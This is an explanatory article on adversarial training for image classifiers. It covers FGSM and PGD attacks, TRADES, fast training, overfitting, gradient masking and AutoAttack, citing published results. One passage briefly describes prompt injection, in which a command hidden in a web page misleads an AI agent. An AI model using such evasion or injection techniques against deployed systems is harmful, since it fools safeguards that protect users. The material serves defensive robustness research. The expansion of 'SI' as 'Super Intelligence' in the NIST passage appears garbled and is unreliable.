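# Adversarial Training: Robustness Gains, Costs and Effects on Fairness

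## What adversarial examples are and how training uses them

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for small changes to an input that make the model answer wrongly, then train the model on the changed inputs. The best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda". The researchers then added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, far too little for a person to notice. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon", according to a caption in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

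Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy much less than changes chosen to fool it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and accuracy was still 51%. They then used a search to find changes that would make the classifier fail. These changes were about a sixteenth as large as the random noise, and they reduced accuracy to zero.

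Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and made a first attempt at training on them, but their method of finding the examples was too slow for wide use. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found a method fast enough to use during training. The general idea is older, since researchers had shown by 2004 that spammers could get past simple spam filters in much the same way.

### Threat models and budgets

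An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the model gives a wrong or different output. Without a limit, anyone could fool an image classifier by painting over the whole picture. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which defines the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

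For images, the attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker independently raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The changes can be visible, but they must be small enough that the right answer stays the same. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of a quarter of the brightness range. Anyone can see changes that large, but people still read the digits without difficulty.

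Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under a simple attack with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range.

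The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing to an official vocabulary. It released a new draft of its taxonomy on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", a shift in emphasis from the panda example. SI is the agency's abbreviation for Super Intelligence, and "agentic" refers to systems that act on a user's behalf.

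In the previous edition, NIST (2025) classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. In poisoning attacks, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process. NIST also defines prompt injection, an attack on language models that exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party. For example, an attacker might hide a command in a web page that an AI agent will read. Limits on pixel changes do not apply to such an attack, so its threat model has to specify which text the attacker controls.

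Even for images, researchers use a pixel budget partly because it is convenient. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred pictures rather than using the mathematical searches common in research. A model with high robust accuracy at a pixel budget of 8/255 may have no special protection against a cropped logo.

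### How a search finds the change

Attacks and training both use the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A model's loss on the panda photograph is about 0.1 if it gives "panda" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "panda" a probability of 0.01.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each quantity that could change, the rate at which the loss would rise if that quantity increased slightly and everything else stayed fixed. Ordinary training computes the gradient for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the pixel values, and moves each pixel value in the direction that raises the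 loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon", lowers the loss for that label instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda picture, does this in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region after each.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough. Their arithmetic applies even to a very simple classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n input values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the total by ε × m × n. With 100,000 values, weights of average size 1 and a shift of 0.01 per value, the total moves by 1,000. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out.

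Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered within a budget of 0.25. Deep networks are more complicated, but they are built largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because those parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is why the same kind of alteration fools them. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that help with classification but don't match what people perceive. The training method is the same whichever explanation is right.

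### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, D for the distribution from which the data come, δ for the change to the input, S for the set of permitted changes, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss on an input as large as possible while the parameters are fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that make the average of those largest losses as small as possible. Ordinary training omits the maximum and minimizes the average loss on unchanged inputs.

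The program alternates between searching for adversarial examples and updating the model. It takes a small batch of inputs, runs the search on each, replaces them with the changed versions while keeping the correct labels, and makes one small update to the parameters. It then discards the changed inputs and searches again on the next batch, because the old examples may no longer fool the updated model. Mądry and colleagues trained on the changed inputs alone, but Goodfellow and colleagues also used the clean inputs and gave the two losses equal weight.

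The update treats the worst change as fixed, although a different change may be worst once the parameters have moved. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies the update if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks. They justify the update empirically instead, by showing that the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training.

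If training could bring the value of the formula close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used to find it. That would be much more useful than a defence against one known attack. But this guarantee would cover only changes in S, and for a large network the search finds a damaging change without proof that it is the most damaging one. Training therefore minimises an estimate of the inner maximum that can be too low.

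In early tests on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, so the gain came from searching for harmful perturbations and not from added variety in the training data. The adversarially trained network was still confident when it was fooled, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

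Error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one comparison. But NIST warns in its 2025 edition that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and that it takes a lot of computation because the search for adversarial examples has to run throughout training.

### Testing a model and training it

The same search for adversarial examples can be used for testing or training. In testing, researchers run it against a finished model and report which inputs fool the model, without changing it. Red teaming, the organised search for flaws in an AI system, is testing in this sense. In adversarial training, developers train the model on those inputs with their correct labels, which changes its parameters. A developer who announces thorough adversarial testing is therefore claiming only to have measured the model's robustness.

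After training, a network also has to be tested with a different search from the one used to train it. Training lowers the loss at the points its own search finds, which may be a small and unrepresentative sample of those the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget. The networks fitted those examples so closely that they did poorly on ordinary images. Testing with FGSM alone would have made them look robust, but they had no robustness against PGD.

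A weak test can make a defence appear more accurate than is possible. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence, tested only with FGSM, with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7 of the brightness range. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every picture the same label, so its accuracy against the best attack within that budget cannot have been 70%.

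Robust accuracy is therefore always relative to an attack, and a stronger attack can only bring it down. Mądry and colleagues tested their own MNIST network, which they had trained with PGD, at a budget of 0.3:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 98.8% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps from one starting point | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starting points | 89.3% |

The last figure is the one to quote, though it is only an upper limit because an untried attack might lower it further. This network holds up well, with only a small decline from row to row. For defences in general, NIST recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that passed weak tests and later failed strong ones.

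### Fairness, and a method with a similar name

The training objective is an average over all inputs and does not control how protection is spread among them. A model could reach a good average by protecting pictures of cars very well and pictures of cats badly. NIST briefly notes trade-offs between robustness and fairness, but "fairness" has several meanings in this literature. Fairness between output classes means that the model has similar clean and robust accuracy for every class. Fairness between groups of people means that the model gives favourable predictions, or recognises true positives, at similar rates for, say, men and women. Fairness between similar individuals means that two people who are alike in the respects relevant to the task get similar outputs, even if they differ in sex or race.

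Adversarial debiasing is a fairness method whose name makes it easy to confuse with adversarial training. Developers train two networks together. The first makes the main prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The second, the adversary, uses the first network's output to predict a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex. The developers adjust the first network so that its predictions stay accurate while the adversary's get worse. They do not search for altered inputs or set a perturbation budget, so successful debiasing is not evidence that the model would withstand an adversarial example.

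## Training a CIFAR-10 image classifier with PGD

Much of the research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image.

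RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes for comparison one network trained without adversarial training. Its accuracy is 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255.

### From a linear score to FGSM

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies three input values by the weights 1, −2 and 3 and adds the products to get a score. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), the score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the output is "cat".

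An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.15 wants to push the score below zero. Lowering the first value by 0.15 reduces the score by 0.15. Raising the second by the same amount reduces it by 0.30, because its weight is −2, and lowering the third reduces it by 0.45. Together, these changes reduce the score by 0.15 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.9, to −0.3, which changes the answer to "dog".

No other change within the budget lowers the score further. Each value affects the score separately, so the attacker should spend the whole budget on every value and has only the direction to choose, which depends on the sign of the weight. (If the values are brightnesses, the third one has to stop at 0 instead of −0.05. The score is then −0.15, and the answer is still "dog".)

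The attacker needed a large budget when the input had only three values, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If every weight has a size of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. That is slightly more than in the first example, although the budget is about a fifth as large and the weights are at least a hundred times smaller.

A deep network has no single list of weights, but for a small change to the image the gradient of the loss can stand in for one. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method:

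$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The formula uses only the sign of each entry, because the attacker can change every pixel value by the full budget, whether its effect on the loss is large or small.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM finds the exact worst possible change when the model is logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. The margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. The worst attack always reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training can subtract that amount and train on the reduced margin without searching for an attack. In the three-value example, a margin of 0.6 becomes −0.3. Training can then raise the reduced margin by increasing the original margin or by shrinking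 the weights.

FGSM assumes that a network is close to linear around each image, which is only an approximation for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces, and the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of them. FGSM still fools ordinary networks easily, but because the gradient can change at each crossing, a single step based on the gradient at the start may miss a much more damaging change nearby.

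### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking short steps and computing the gradient again after each one. It starts from a random change δ⁰, with every entry between −ε and ε, and repeats this update:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\big),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\Big)$$

The step size is α, and "clip" brings any entry that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit, which is the projection that gives the method its name. Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and one pixel value starts 5/255 above its original brightness. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 7/255 above the original and then to 9/255, which clip reduces to 8/255. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down. The permitted range is 16/255 wide and ten steps cover 20/255,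 so a pixel value can get from one end of the range to the other.

PGD might still stop at a poor solution, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD should therefore resist other gradient attacks too. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

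### The training loop

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, which have been common settings for years. Training with these settings goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of 128 training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, draw a random starting change of between −8/255 and 8/255 for every pixel value.
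3. Run the changed images through the network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Leave the network's parameters alone.
4. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Cut back any change larger than 8/255, and any value outside the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken ten steps.
6. Compute the loss on the final images with their original labels, and update the parameters to lower it.
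7. Discard the changed images and go on to the next batch.

An epoch, one pass through the 50,000 training images, takes about 390 batches. Gonçalves and colleagues train for 100 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, starts at 0.1 and falls to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 75 and again at epoch 90. Each image gets a new random start in every epoch, so the network trains on about 100 different altered versions of it.

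### The 2017 result

Mądry and colleagues used almost the same procedure in 2017, with seven steps of 2/255 instead of ten. Their network was a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, with layers ten times wider than usual. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, the results at a budget of 8/255 were:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
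| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to nearly half and lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and it was much lower than on handwritten digits. The network did better against attackers who could not see inside it. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker built the altered images on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0%, hardly lower than on unaltered images, when the copy had ordinary training.

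The wide layers mattered because a network can be too small for PGD training to work. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks could learn the task from unaltered images but gave the same answer for every image when trained with PGD. A robust network has to give the right answer throughout a small box around each image, and separating these boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points.

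The 2017 result has also held up well against attacks developed over the several years since. RobustBench lists the method with a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the original 45.8%, and a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by dividing a network's failures into two groups. Clean error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right at first but gets wrong after some permitted change. These images lie too close to the boundary between one answer and another. Robust error is the sum of the two:

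$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

On RobustBench, the network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about 13 of every 100 test images without an attack and another 43 under attack. It classifies the remaining 44 correctly even when attacked. Most of its failures are boundary errors, so moving the decision boundary away from the images could help more than improving accuracy on clean ones.

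Reducing either clean error or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which the inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in segments of length ε. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no clean error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. CIFAR-10 images do not alternate like this, so the example proves only that such a conflict is possible.

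The TRADES training loss has a separate term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) denotes the probabilities that the network gives to the ten classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes any difference between the network's predictions before and after the attack. This attack looks for the change to the image that alters the prediction most, whereas Mądry and colleagues look for the change that makes the correct label least likely. It has to start with a little random noise, because at the original image the two predictions are identical and the penalty's gradient is zero.

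The number β sets the weight of the penalty. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, but later papers use β.) They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with several values of β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only one point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another two. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point across the whole range of β. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier.

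With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under the same attack. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.08% on RobustBench, nine points higher than that of the 2017 network, which has the same architecture. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries. But later work on early stopping showed that the TRADES loss accounts for less of the improvement than it appears to.

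### What the search costs

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the search for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes. A forward pass runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training iteration takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation, so the total is equivalent to about three forward passes.

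A search step takes about as much compute as two forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary iteration, because it needs the gradient only for the pixel values, not the parameters. Ten steps therefore take 20. TRADES needs one more pass to get the predictions on the clean image for the search. Its final update covers both the clean and the altered image, so it takes six instead of three. The total is 27 forward passes, nine times an ordinary iteration. By the same count, the plain method of Mądry and colleagues with ten steps would take 23, almost eight times an ordinary iteration.

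*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the seven-step CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues took about four days on a single graphics processor of the time. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, other teams had used 53 or 128 processors.

### Free and fast training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that much of this work was redundant. Standard adversarial training runs one backward pass through the network for each search step and another to update the parameters. But a single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the image and the parameters with little extra computation. "Free" training uses these gradients to update the parameters and the change to the image at the same time.

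This gives each image only one search step per update. To compensate, the program trains on each batch several times in a row, typically eight, so that the change to each image can build up as the parameters are updated. It divides the number of epochs by the same factor to keep the total computation constant. When a new batch arrives, the search starts from the change left over from the previous batch, even though the images are different.

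On CIFAR-10, free training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for seven-step PGD training, and its clean accuracy was about a point lower. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 41.47%, two and a half points below that of the 2017 network. Researchers still use free training to save computing, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

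In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to FGSM, which most researchers had given up on for training. They changed the method to start from a random point within the budget before taking the single step. They also used a step of 10/255, larger than the budget of 8/255, and clipped any excess back to the limit. Each epoch takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones, because it needs one backward pass for the image and another for the parameters.

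They then borrowed two methods from a competition in fast training. One was a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and the other was arithmetic with fewer digits. These helped every kind of adversarial training. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach a robust accuracy of about 45%:

| Method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, original code | 205 | 4,966 |
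| Free, original code | 205 | 674 |
| PGD, 7 steps, with the faster methods | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, with the faster methods | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with random start, with the faster methods | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the reduction in training time, from three and a half days to six minutes, came from the shorter schedule, faster arithmetic and a smaller network, which together brought PGD down to 17.5 minutes. Replacing the seven-step search with one step then made training a little under three times as fast.

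FGSM is a weak attack, so a network trained on it might only look robust. Wong and colleagues checked this on small networks for handwritten digits, using a method that can prove no permitted change to an image alters the network's answer. At a budget of 0.1, they proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. The method is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so researchers still have to test those with attacks.

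### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail suddenly, a problem Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. When they left out the random start, robust accuracy under PGD was 0.00% at the end of training, although clean accuracy was still 85.18%. The same failure occurred with a random start and a step size of 16/255.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255. Training seemed to go well until around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought the network had become twice as robust.

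The explanation lies in FGSM's assumption that the gradient stays the same throughout the permitted region. If it does, the single step finds the worst change. Early in training this is nearly true, and PGD never found a loss more than 5% higher than FGSM did. But the network is trained only to classify the FGSM images correctly. It can do this by becoming robust, or by making its loss curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there points to a harmless change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The two pointed in similar directions until the collapse, when the similarity fell sharply.

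Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, about as large as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, stopping before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Wong and colleagues had thought that a random start helped by giving the network more varied examples, since plain FGSM always moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to use only changes at the edge too. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD, so variety could not be what mattered.

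*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead proposes that the random start helps a network recover once a collapse has begun. In its main experiment, the program trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. This shows that a network can recover without a random start, but the recovery relied on PGD, so it is weaker evidence about what a random start does by itself. Both experiments produced robust networks without a random start.

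A random start also only partly solves the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. In longer training runs, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. A developer can limit the damage by testing the model with PGD on a few training images during training and stopping when accuracy drops.

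Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign to reduce the bending directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient at an image differs in direction from the gradient at a random nearby point. This prevented the collapse at all the budgets they tried, up to 16/255. It helps less at the usual 8/255, where RobustBench lists 43.93% robust accuracy and 79.84% clean accuracy for GradAlign, against 43.21% and 83.34% for the fast method without it.

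*SORA* (2026) proposes second-order attacks for fast training, which use both the gradient and how it changes, information that FGSM lacks when the loss is curved. Its experiments include plain FGSM training as a baseline because it is known to collapse.

### Robust overfitting

Full PGD training avoids the sudden collapse, but the network still overfits gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% as training continued for another 100 epochs. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising over the same period, because the network was fitting those images in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

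The decline surprised researchers because ordinary deep networks seldom get worse with longer training. Rice and colleagues found the same decline with TRADES, with FGSM training and on three other image datasets. It was worst on ImageNet, where robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and the best robust accuracy reached during training was lower. Larger networks were more robust overall, but their robust accuracy also declined.

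Early stopping, the simplest remedy, worked about as well as any other. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, regularly tested the network on attacked copies of them during training, and kept the version that did best. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, only 0.2 points below the best version as judged on those test images. They also tried penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images, but none of these methods, when trained to the end, beat early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier gave the only clear improvement, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

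Early stopping also changed how researchers should read earlier comparisons. The published TRADES result came from a network that had stopped near its peak. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped plain PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Much of what looked like the benefit of a better loss was the benefit of stopping at the right time. The AutoAttack results on RobustBench fit this:

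| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Free, Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Fast, Wong and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |

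The first number in a wide network's name is its depth and the second is its width. Rice and colleagues' network is twice as wide as the TRADES network, so its size may account for part of its score.

More recent work concerns the labels. In ordinary training, the label for a picture of a cat sets the target probability at 100% for "cat" and zero for everything else, even after an attack has made the picture look more like a dog. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues which found that such hard labels often lead to robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues replace them with softer labels based on the network's own predictions, so that an altered cat might count as mostly cat and partly dog. Bartoldson and colleagues report a preliminary finding that the attacks used in training sometimes change an image so much that its original label no longer fits, which would help to explain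 why softer labels work.

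## Published defences that failed stronger attacks

Several published defences seemed to match or beat PGD training until other researchers attacked them with stronger methods and brought their accuracy close to zero.

### Gradient masking

The usual cause is gradient masking, in which gradients are a poor guide for an attack, so a weak model looks robust. This can happen when the loss is flat. For example, if a network scores an image 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the usual formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss has a clear gradient. If every score is multiplied by 100, the network still classifies every image the same way, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and both the loss and its gradient become zero. PGD moves each pixel value according to the sign of the gradient,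 so it stays where it started.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. An improved PGD attack on the ordinary loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores brought it down to 41.16%. (The network's designers had used a suitable attack themselves and reported 43.17%.)

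A loss can also be too jagged for an attack to follow its slope reliably. For example, if x runs from 0 to 1 across the permitted range of one pixel value and the loss is x + 0.1 sin(1000x), the loss rises by about 1 from one end to the other, so the attacker should increase x. But the slope at any point is 1 + 100 cos(1000x), which is negative almost half the time. An attack that follows the slope keeps reversing direction, while one that compares the two ends finds the right direction.

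Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using a different technique for each cause of obfuscation.

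Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This rounding has no useful gradient, so Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but used a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a claimed accuracy of 80%. Their attack reduced this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding.

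Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy.

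Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker has no budget limit.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Many researchers came to treat a defence without these signs as free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake because the signs do not cover every case.

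### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test any defence without adjustment, since badly chosen settings were a common reason for weak results. It combines four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of these are automatic versions of PGD. Plain PGD uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on what that size is. Automatic PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

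One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which avoids the scaling problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. With scores of 200, 100 and 0 it is still −0.5, so scaling up the scores no longer flattens the loss. AutoAttack uses a close variant of this formula and targets nine wrong classes in turn.

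The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that reaches the boundary between two classes, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that move the network's scores towards a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The results of Croce and Hein on four CIFAR-10 networks show how much the attacks differ:

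| Network | Clean | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Network with very large scores | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
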